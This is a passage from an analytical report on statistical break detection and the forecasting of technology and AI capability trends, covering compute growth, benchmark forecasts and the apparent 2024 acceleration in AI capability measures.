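Of the seven accelerations, five ended after four to seven years, and the other two were still going when the data ended. This tally is illustrative and can't show how long breaks usually last, because most of these cases became well known after something dramatic happened. Very short accelerations are also missing, since a break test can't detect a phase shorter than the test's minimum length, and this makes new rates look more durable than they are.

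When a fast phase ended, the old rate didn't necessarily return. Processor prices then fell faster than they had before their acceleration, while DRAM prices fell more slowly than they had before theirs.

Knowing what caused a break may help to predict how long the new rate will last. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* describes a study of weapons production in the Second World War, when demand rose for reasons unrelated to price. Prices fell faster as production grew, then fell more slowly again when the war ended. A forecaster could have expected that break to be temporary because it depended on wartime demand.

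### What a proper count would require

No published study appears to have counted how often new rates of progress lasted across a representative set of technologies. Wang and colleagues come closest because they applied the same detector to every series. A proper count would also need a list of technologies chosen without looking at their charts, including those whose progress stopped or reversed.

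Researchers would have to fix the detector's threshold and minimum phase length in advance. They would then run it year by year on the data available at the time, recording each alarm even if later revisions removed the break. Running it only on the complete series would miss the false alarms that a forecaster would have faced.

They would also need a fixed rule for deciding whether a break lasted. For example, a new rate could count as lasting if average progress over the five years after the alarm was closer to the new rate than to the old one. Under this rule, noise would make a lasting change look temporary about 13% of the time if the rate changed by as much as the series' yearly volatility, and 29% of the time if it changed by half as much.

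The main obstacle is a shortage of data. Each case might need ten years of data before the break, five to detect it and five more to see whether it lasted. Half of the 53 series that Farmer and Lafond used are too short for even one case. Estimating the share of breaks that last to within ten percentage points would take about 100 detected breaks. If a break occurred every 25 years in each series and the detector caught them all, finding 100 would take 2,500 years of data in total, and the 53 series together contain about 1,000.

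## Break detectors tested where the right answer is known

Even experts looking at the same chart disagree about where the breaks are. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, asked 14 specialists to mark sudden changes in 1,500 series of measurements, such as the response times of successive versions of a program. At least two specialists marked the same change in 3,286 cases, but five did so in only 618. In about a third of the tasks, the specialists were unsure or could not tell a change from noise.

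Simulated series avoid this disagreement, so they can give a detector's true hit rate and false-alarm rate.

### A simulated doubling in the pace of AI progress

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used simulated series to test a detector of faster AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, so that

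score = S(α(C − D))

where S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting this equation to a large table of scores puts all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

For the test, they invented the models and the benchmarks. In the example in their appendix, 600 models come out at random times between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises at a rate that would add 3.5 units over the decade, then speeds up at the start of 2027. Each model's capability includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Thirty benchmarks get harder at the original rate throughout. They test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discard scores below 5% or above 95%.

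The detector estimates capabilities from the remaining scores and fits a line with one bend, mainly to frontier models, which are those that set a new record on release. The fit also determines the date of the bend. The detector raises an alarm if the slope after the bend is more than a set multiple of the slope before it. Ho and colleagues set that multiple at two when they applied the detector to real data.

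The tests covered twofold, fourfold and eightfold accelerations, with noise from half to four times a baseline level. With baseline noise and every model accelerating, the detector flagged a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Raising the noise from the lowest level to the highest made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. That difference is probably small because a few fast-improving models are enough to set the records that the detector follows.

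The detector had a high false-alarm rate: in simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. The paper refers readers to its appendix for a breakdown, but the appendix doesn't contain one. The appendix also lists different settings from the main text, including accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times, so it is unclear which runs produced the published figures.

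Ho and colleagues call the detector ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. Epoch AI's own summary of the work reports that the method reliably detects a doubling within two to three months, but omits the false-alarm rate.

### What should determine the delay

A short calculation helps to interpret these results. Suppose that n models have come out at an even pace in the T years since a bend, each with independent noise of standard deviation s. If the analyst knows the old line exactly, the standard error of the estimated change in slope is about

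s√3 / (T√n)

With a steady supply of models, n grows in proportion to T, so the standard error is proportional to 1/T^1.5. The time needed to detect a slope change δ is therefore proportional to (s/δ)^(2/3). Eight times as much noise should make detection take four times as long, close to the factor of 4.1 that Ho and colleagues found.

The same formula implies that larger accelerations should be much easier to detect. An eightfold acceleration adds seven times as much slope as a doubling, so it should take about a quarter of the time to detect. But size made little difference in the simulations, and the detector found fourfold accelerations only slightly sooner than twofold or eightfold ones. Ho and colleagues describe this as surprising.

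One possible reason is that the detector must wait for a few new frontier models to appear, however fast progress has become. Another is that noise triggered many of the alarms, so they would have occurred with or without an acceleration.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Li, 2026) found an example of the second problem in simulated ecological data. A test that looks for growing variability as an early warning of a sudden shift gave a warning 73% to 74% of the time, whether the coming shift was half the size of the noise or five times as large. Li concluded that the test was probably detecting noise. A hit rate that hardly depends on the size of the change is a reason to check the false-alarm rate before trusting the detector.

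### Why a free breakpoint near the end causes false alarms

Halving the length T of the final segment makes the standard error of its slope 2.8 times as large, so the slope of a very short final segment is almost meaningless. The table applies the formula to the appendix's example settings, which give 60 models a year. It shows how often the estimated slope would more than double by chance when there has been no break.

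| Length of final segment | Models in it | False alarms, baseline noise | False alarms, four times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 23% | 43% |
| 2 months | 10 | 2% | 30% |
| 3 months | 15 | Under 0.1% | 16% |
| 6 months | 30 | Under 0.1% | 0.3% |

These rates assume the analyst fixed the date of the bend in advance. If the detector estimates the date instead, it can place the bend just before a few unusually good models at the end of the series. Even in series without a break, the best-fitting breakpoint tends to fall near one of the ends. A bend near the end may improve the fit only slightly while making the final slope several times steeper.

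The table's results are also optimistic because they use every model. With these settings, only about 12 models a year would set a record, so three months of frontier models would contain about three points.

The detector's rule makes this worse because it compares the ratio of the two slopes with a fixed number, regardless of how uncertain the second slope is. It flags a ratio of three based on four models but not a ratio of 1.9 based on 40 models, although the second is much stronger evidence of a change. Dividing the slope change by its standard error would fix this. A minimum length for the final segment, as in the Bai–Perron test, would also help.

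### One threshold controls speed and false alarms

A lower threshold detects a real acceleration sooner, but noise also triggers more false alarms. The next table shows the size of this trade-off, using the same settings with baseline noise and a single check two months after a date fixed in advance.

| Alarm if the slope ratio exceeds | False-alarm rate | Hit rate for a true doubling |
|---|---|---|
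| 1.25 | 30% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 86% |
| 1.75 | 6% | 70% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |

With a threshold of two, any single check will miss half of all true doublings, however long we wait, because the estimated ratio is as likely to fall below two as above it. With a lower threshold, more data is the only way to improve the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at once. At 1.5, one more month would raise the hit rate from 86% to 97.5% and cut the false-alarm rate from 14% to 2.5%.

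If an analyst checks repeatedly, the error rates build up. *CHASM* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in continuous streams of data, uses two standard measures for this situation: the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the average delay in detecting a real change.

The cumulative-sum chart, which dates from 1954, shows the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. It adds up recent deviations from the old average and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. For a chart designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation, raising the threshold from four standard deviations to five increases the average time to a false alarm from 168 observations to 465. The average delay in detecting a real shift rises only from 8.4 observations to 10.4. That is worthwhile for a factory that measures hourly, but with yearly data the extra delay is two years.

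### Detectors compared with human judgement

Simulations can make a detector look more accurate than it is if the simulated data follow the same assumptions as the detector. Van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, criticise the field for relying on such tests. The experiment by Ho and colleagues has this weakness because it generates lines with one bend and then fits lines with one bend.

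Van den Burg and Williams instead collected 37 real series, including oil prices, national incomes and the flow of the Nile. Five people marked the breaks in each, using charts without titles, dates or values so that they couldn't rely on knowledge of events such as the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers also mixed in five simulated series as a check. All five people found no break in the one simulated series without any, but two missed the break in a simulated series with a repeating seasonal pattern.

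They then ran 14 methods, one of which simply reports that no series ever has a break. Their main score, F1, combines precision (the share of reported breaks that match a human mark) with recall (the share of human marks that the method found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detection counted as correct if it fell within five time steps of a break that an annotator had marked. The start of every series also counted as a break that every annotator and every method had found, to avoid dividing by zero. A method that never reports a break therefore gets some credit. If every annotator marked one real break, it would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

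On the single-variable series, this do-nothing method scored 0.645. Only four of the 13 real methods did better with their default settings. The best was binary segmentation, which finds the most convincing break, splits the series there and then searches each half. It scored 0.698. No method was significantly better than doing nothing. The researchers had picked series that looked as if they might contain a break, so reporting none would probably score higher on ordinary series.

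Choosing the best settings for each series using the human answers raised the top score to 0.886. A real user couldn't do this, because it requires already knowing where the breaks are.

Newer tests on software data give better results but show the same gap. Across the 12 methods that Costa and colleagues tested, the average F1 was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 with the best settings for each series. Most of the improvement came from fewer false detections, which raised average precision from 72% to 92%. They excluded series with fewer than 50 points, which would rule out most of the technology records in the Performance Curve Database.

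Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, tested 25 detection methods on 174 time series in which Mozilla engineers had marked the breaks. They also combined four methods by vote, which directly measures the trade-off between missed breaks and false alarms.

| Methods that must agree | Precision | Recall |
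|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58% | 89% |
| 2 of 4 | 77% | 83% |
| 3 of 4 | 86% | 75% |
| 4 of 4 | 94% | 66% |

The recall figures are inflated, because a method that never reports a break would score 27% under the same rules. Mozilla's existing detector is even stricter, requiring a change of more than 2% and a t-statistic above seven, whereas an ordinary significance test requires a t-statistic of about two. In the test, its precision was 99% but its recall was only 58%.

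The detector made more errors in everyday use than in the test. Over one year, Mozilla's staff judged 2,203 groups of alerts to be real and 488 to be false, so about 18% of the resolved groups were false. Another 1,221 were unresolved. The test's standard may be looser because a detection counted as correct if it matched any one annotator's mark.

The four methods in the table are all offline, meaning they use the whole series, including the data after each break. Someone watching for an acceleration in AI needs an online method, which works as the data arrive. Besbes and colleagues tested nine online methods, and with default settings, eight scored no higher than a method that never reports a break. The ninth, which continually updates the probability that a break has just occurred, scored 0.63, while Mozilla's detector scored 0.71.

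These tests also mostly concern abrupt changes, often in the level of a series. A slope change is harder to detect early because the gap between the old path and the new one starts at zero.

### Gradual accelerations

The simulated acceleration was sudden, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real one might be more continuous. If the rate of progress doubles steadily over two years instead of overnight, the extra progress is a quarter of what a sudden doubling would have added after one year, and half after two. A detector that needs a given amount of extra progress to raise an alarm will therefore raise it later, and the date it gives for the bend will have little meaning.

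A gradual acceleration can go undetected if the period used to define the normal trend keeps moving forward. The trend's slope then rises along with the pace of progress, so the latest results may never look unusual. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which examines how AI companies could measure accelerations, recommends fixing that period. An alternative to searching for a bend is to compare how well straight lines and smoothly accelerating curves predict new data, as Epoch AI did in its later work on real measures.

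### Correlated and lasting shocks

In the simulation, each model's luck is independent of every other model's. Real models often share training data, techniques or an earlier base model, so one lucky advance can raise a whole group of results. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) warns that assuming much too little correlation can increase false positives. If neighbouring errors in a long series have a correlation of 0.5, a test that ignores it would give false positives about 26% of the time instead of the intended 5%, even with the break date fixed in advance.

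Correlation also makes real breaks harder to identify. In Li's simulations with 18 observations and two very large level shifts, one common method found the right number of breaks 75% of the time when the noise was independent, but only 35% of the time when the correlation was 0.6. Another method stayed much more accurate, but Li didn't test either on series without a break, so the simulations don't measure how often each would raise a false alarm.

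If shocks last, the two-to-three-month detection time is far too optimistic. The simulation uses the fixed-line model, so its noise averages out as more models are tested, but under a random walk the uncertainty from lasting shocks remains. If yearly volatility were half the size of yearly progress, as it roughly was for transistors, the expected path after the rate of progress doubled would take about a year to move two standard errors away from the old trend. This holds even if the analyst knows the old rate exactly and can measure capability perfectly.

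In global temperature data, noise hid an apparent bend in the trend. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, applied break tests to four temperature records from 1850 to 2023 and couldn't confirm a recent acceleration. Two years later, Foster and Rahmstorf used the same statistical method but first removed estimated natural variation from the data, and they did find an acceleration, according to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*. Removing the noise made the acceleration detectable, but the result depends on estimating the natural variation correctly. AI researchers have no comparably well-understood source of noise to subtract.

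### Changing benchmarks

The simulation makes benchmarks harder at a steady rate and assigns models to them at random. In reality, developers choose which results to publish, and researchers create new benchmarks as old ones become too easy. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them. It would then also overestimate the capability of a model that does well on one. Several such overestimates in a row could look like an acceleration until later scores corrected them.

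The simulated noise may also contain too few outliers. Ho and colleagues used a normal distribution, in which extreme values are rare, but three of the four statistical tests they ran on the gaps between their fitted model and real data rejected that distribution. If real capability estimates contain more outliers than the simulation did, the true false-alarm rate would be higher than the measured one, because a single exceptional model near the end of the series can trigger a false alarm.

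## Forecasts of earlier AI trends and benchmarks, checked against results

Old forecasts about AI are a harder test than simulated series, because the forecasters couldn't choose what would happen. Two kinds are now old enough to score: forecasts of how much computing power developers would use to train models, and forecasts of how well models would do on particular benchmarks.

### A real break in training compute, and a slope that was too steep

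Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated training compute for some of the largest models since 2012 and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months. An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. OpenAI was very uncertain about the future, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the fast growth would soon stop.

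In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used data on 123 models, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original trend. They confirmed the break but found much slower growth after it than OpenAI had. Later estimates in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* and *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) are close to the 2022 estimate.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
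|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959–2012 | About 2 years | 1.4× |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2009 | 21 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI, leading language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

The faster growth has now lasted about 14 years, while five of the seven accelerations counted earlier for other technologies ended within seven years.

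OpenAI's slope was roughly right for the years it covered. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to 2012–2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. They thought the most likely explanation was that large companies began spending far more on a few projects in late 2015, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. These models used about 100 times as much compute as others of their time. Fitting a single line through small early models and a few huge later ones makes the slope steeper, even if the jump happened only once. If this explanation is right, OpenAI found a real change in slope but overestimated it because the fit included a level shift.

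The estimate was also very uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months for 2012–2017, which includes all the later estimates. Over five years, those limits imply growth of between about 800-fold and nearly three million-fold.

A simple backtest shows how much a forecast depends on its slope and starting point. The table lists forecasts of the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One set of forecasts starts from AlphaGo Zero, which held the record for training compute in late 2017, and the other starts from GPT-3.

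| Assumed growth | From AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | From GPT-3, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2 years (the old rate) | 15 times too low | 25 times too low |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 5,600 times too high | 14 times too high |
| 5× a year | 60 times too high | 1.3 times too high |

A forecaster who extended the trend from the latest record in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, would have done better to ignore the trend break. AlphaGo Zero was so far above other models that starting from it gives a forecast 60 times too high, even with the right growth rate.

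The 5× rate was known only later. Using data up to June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the largest ones. Extrapolated from GPT-3, the lower rate gives a forecast 2.6 times too low, and the higher rate gives one 3.3 times too high. By June 2020, eight to ten years of data after the break were therefore enough for a usable forecast.

### Two early reports that the fast growth was over

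Starting from an outlier can also make growth seem to have stopped. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. But the rest of the field was still catching up with AlphaGo Zero, so the record rose little while typical models' compute kept growing. When Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, it still found that compute growth in the largest models had slowed, but only to about 4.2× a year.

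In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the 3.4-month trend and calculated that training the largest model would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. They therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years, but it had already broken. They described it as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, although their own figures put GPT-3 at less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied.

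They were right that the trend could not last, but showing that a growth rate is unsustainable doesn't show what rate will replace it. Growth slowed much less than their report suggested. They expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms than on more compute, but the compute used for leading language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

### Why test scores are hard to forecast early

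Training compute has no fixed upper limit, but a test score can't go above 100%. Forecasters therefore often assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z, the log-odds of a correct answer, rises steadily with time or compute. Suppose z rises by 1 each year and the benchmark score starts at 2%.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
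| Score | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% | 89% |

In year 2, a forecaster who assumes the latest yearly gain will repeat predicts a score of 29% for year 4, but the score turns out to be 53%. In year 4, the same method predicts 100% for year 6, but the score is 89%. The first forecast is too low and the second too high, even though the underlying rate of progress is constant.

Fitting the S-curve directly avoids this problem, but its slope is hard to estimate from early scores. On a 500-question test, a score of 2% means ten correct answers. Random variation alone gives that score a standard error of 0.32 in z, or about a third of a year's progress in this example. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 0.09.

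In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already partly do, but badly for tasks it can hardly do at all. For example, a list of important AI abilities from 2016 did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. These abilities either had no scores to extrapolate or had scores too close to zero to be useful.

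Benchmark scores are easier to predict when averaged over many tasks. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) modelled scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, as a function of training compute. Owen adjusted the compute figures because developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on extra data, and this uses more compute than the resulting performance requires. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen found that compute predicted the combined score but not individual task scores.

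The shape of the curve helps explain the difference. Suppose the score on a task rises from 10% to 90% as compute increases tenfold. If a forecaster misjudges the compute needed to reach the midpoint by a factor of about three, the score can be 10% or 90% when the forecast was 50%, a miss of 40 points. If 100 tasks had independent errors of that size, the forecast of their average score would typically miss by only four points. Real errors are partly shared between tasks, so averaging reduces them less. Averaging also replaces many sudden rises with one gradual rise.

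### Professional forecasters and the MATH benchmark

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The two best known were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results for 30 June 2022.

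| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Images altered to fool the model (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Both language results were far into the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but can't explain the MATH miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

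These were human judgements, which can draw on trends, past cases and expert opinion. A mechanical method would have had little to extrapolate from, because the benchmark was new and the best score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected a rise of 0.7 in log-odds, and the actual rise was 2.6.

Nearly all of that rise came from one model, Google's Minerva, whose result appeared on the day the forecasts were due to be scored. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The best published score rises in jumps, so a forecast for a single date can look much more or less accurate than the forecaster's estimate of the trend was.

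Progress did not continue at the pace of the jump. Another year like it would have taken the MATH score to about 93% by June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports an actual score of 69.6%, a rise of only 0.8 in log-odds.

Some forecasters learned quickly from the first miss. For 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Steinhardt had listed sources of improvement, such as larger models and better training on mathematics, and estimated how much each might add. Most of these improvements happened, though Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

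Hypermind's forecasters again forecast much too low a score on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that simply combining two existing systems would give about 74%. In a separate tournament in 2022, generalist forecasters with strong records initially gave only a 5% chance that MATH performance would exceed 55% by 2024, because they had missed the Minerva result. Forecasters who start from an outdated score will underestimate progress even if they have the trend right.

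### Mechanical forecasts of AI agents

Pimpale and colleagues tested six mechanical methods for forecasting the best score at a given date. They divided 38 language models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date, then forecast each later group from all the groups before it.

Two of the methods fitted an S-curve directly to release date or training compute. The other four extended a straight-line trend in a general measure of ability, then used an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The measures were Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

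| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods fitted a straight line to a general measure of ability, either Elo or PC-1, which had risen almost linearly with release date. They used an S-curve only to convert that measure into a benchmark score. Unlike Elo, which has no ceiling, PC-1 stops rising once models have nearly solved all the benchmarks it is based on. The backtest had few leading models to score, and some of its test periods lasted only two months, so it gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

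They then used release date and Elo to forecast January 2026 scores on three tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench has professional cybersecurity challenges. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, where a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline.

The forecasts depended heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup and 62% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple and optimised setups, which were 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Only the 87% forecast is comparable with the best published scores.

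Around the same time, 421 people predicted end-of-2025 scores in a survey by AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results, which allow a rare comparison of human forecasts with those of a mechanical method on the same tests.

| Test | Early best score | Median human forecast | Mechanical forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
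| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

On the first two tests, people and the formula were about equally accurate and missed in the same direction. People did much better on RE-Bench, but the formula had scores from only eight models and no data from optimised setups, so the comparison is biased against it. The RE-Bench result also covers only five of the seven problems.

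The survey's forecasters were much better calibrated than those of 2021. Their 80% intervals contained the result 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the test. Their reasons for forecasting too low on Cybench had little to do with trends. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny that might follow.

Forecasters also had to decide how much weight to give a sudden jump. During the survey period, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low, and those made after it were slightly too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a score well above 50% and later thought this forecast had relied too much on one jump.

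### A ceiling that moved

The SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too high, and at first this seemed to be because some problems were impossible. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the benchmark, which suggests a maximum score of about 84%.

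Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%, and a ceiling of 84% makes a big difference to a forecast. From a score of 75%, a rise of 1 in log-odds leads to 89% with a ceiling of 100%, but only to 80% with a ceiling of 84%.

But models later scored well above 84%, and by September 2026 the best score was 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model can pass a faulty test if it guesses or remembers the particular solution that the test expects, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* confirms that the benchmark was contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of its material in training. Epoch AI also doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to about 80%. Other analyses put the share of such problems at 5% to 10%, and the many models that Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the benchmark. The slow six months may have been partly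 due to chance.

Testers also changed how they ran the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a February 2026 upgrade to Epoch's testing setup that significantly improved models' scores. Someone who combined the old and new scores into one series would see an acceleration that came partly from the upgrade.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Published scores show that it reached 90% between late February and the start of September 2026, so the forecast was good despite the miss at the end of 2025.

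OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scores on the new test started in the steep middle of the S-curve, so they rose far faster than scores had in the last months on the old one. Replacing a nearly solved benchmark with a harder one can therefore make steady progress look like an acceleration.

### Missed breaks, wrong slopes and ceilings

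The table sorts the main misses by their most likely cause.

| Forecast | Miss | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every 3.4 months | Far too high | Slope too steep |
| Compute growth ends, 2021–22 | Too low | Slope measured from an outlier |
| MATH, June 2022 | 38 points too low | Missed jump |
| RE-Bench, mechanical, end of 2025 | 0.40 too low | Missed break and simple setups |
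| Cybench, mechanical, end of 2025 | 16 points too low | Missed break or better setups |
| SWE-bench Verified, mechanical, end of 2025 | 6 points too high | Ceiling or chance |

The causes of the RE-Bench and Cybench misses are the least certain. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning models became common, and warned that the forecasts might therefore be too low. They also noted that developers had put little effort into good setups for Cybench, so some of the later gain may have come from better setups.

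The benchmark misses were limited partly because scores can't exceed their ceiling. The same survey also asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, which has no such limit. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result, a smaller share than for any of the five benchmarks. Many forecasters had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

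## Acceleration reported in AI capability measures since 2024

A single benchmark usually goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a few years, which is too short to show whether AI progress in general has sped up. Researchers have built two measures that last longer, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both appear to rise faster starting in 2024, and there are now about two years of later results to check whether the faster rate lasted.

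### How the two measures work

The ECI puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, but benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double and every benchmark's slope halves. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The original version by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

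METR's measure starts with 228 software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how it works. METR typically had about four engineers attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. It then ran each AI model on the tasks and fitted

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

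where t is the human time in minutes. The time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, meaning a 50% chance of success, so it equals 2^(α/β). With α = 1.2 and β = 0.6 the horizon is four minutes, which is about where GPT-4 stood. The same model would succeed on 23% of 16-minute tasks.

The two measures broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. But the measures cover many of the same models and both draw heavily on coding problems, so they could share errors.

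### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI first reported the break using data that ran to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model released in November 2025. It found that growth in the best ECI score had sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI extended the ECI series back to December 2021 to estimate the old rate, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

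Ho and colleagues applied their break detector to an earlier version of the data. It estimated slopes of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year. The ratio is 1.95, and their rule required more than two, so the detector would not have flagged a real acceleration of this size. A detection would have been weak evidence anyway, because the detector had a 38% false-alarm rate in simulations.

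METR's researchers had already noticed that the time horizon's doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four, which would be an acceleration of 75%. Epoch AI's 40% acceleration would reduce a seven-month doubling time to five months. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into time horizons gives doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months for their two slopes.

The date of the break is less certain than its direction. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break on the ECI. The detection method may explain the gap, because a detector that fits two connected lines can't represent a jump and so tends to place the bend too early. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the trend line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models and is also steeper. The two lines cross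 in early February 2024 if extended backwards.

Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. They chose that date as the worst case, since every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model. Extending the trend slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities. A forecaster who used only the slope from before April 2024 would have done considerably worse, predicting a capability of about 2.2 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. That gap is more than a year of progress at the old rate.

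### Eight curves tested on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well the curves would have forecast later results. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and the index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
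| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Bent line | One line, or two connected lines if the data justify them |
| Slowly steepening line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
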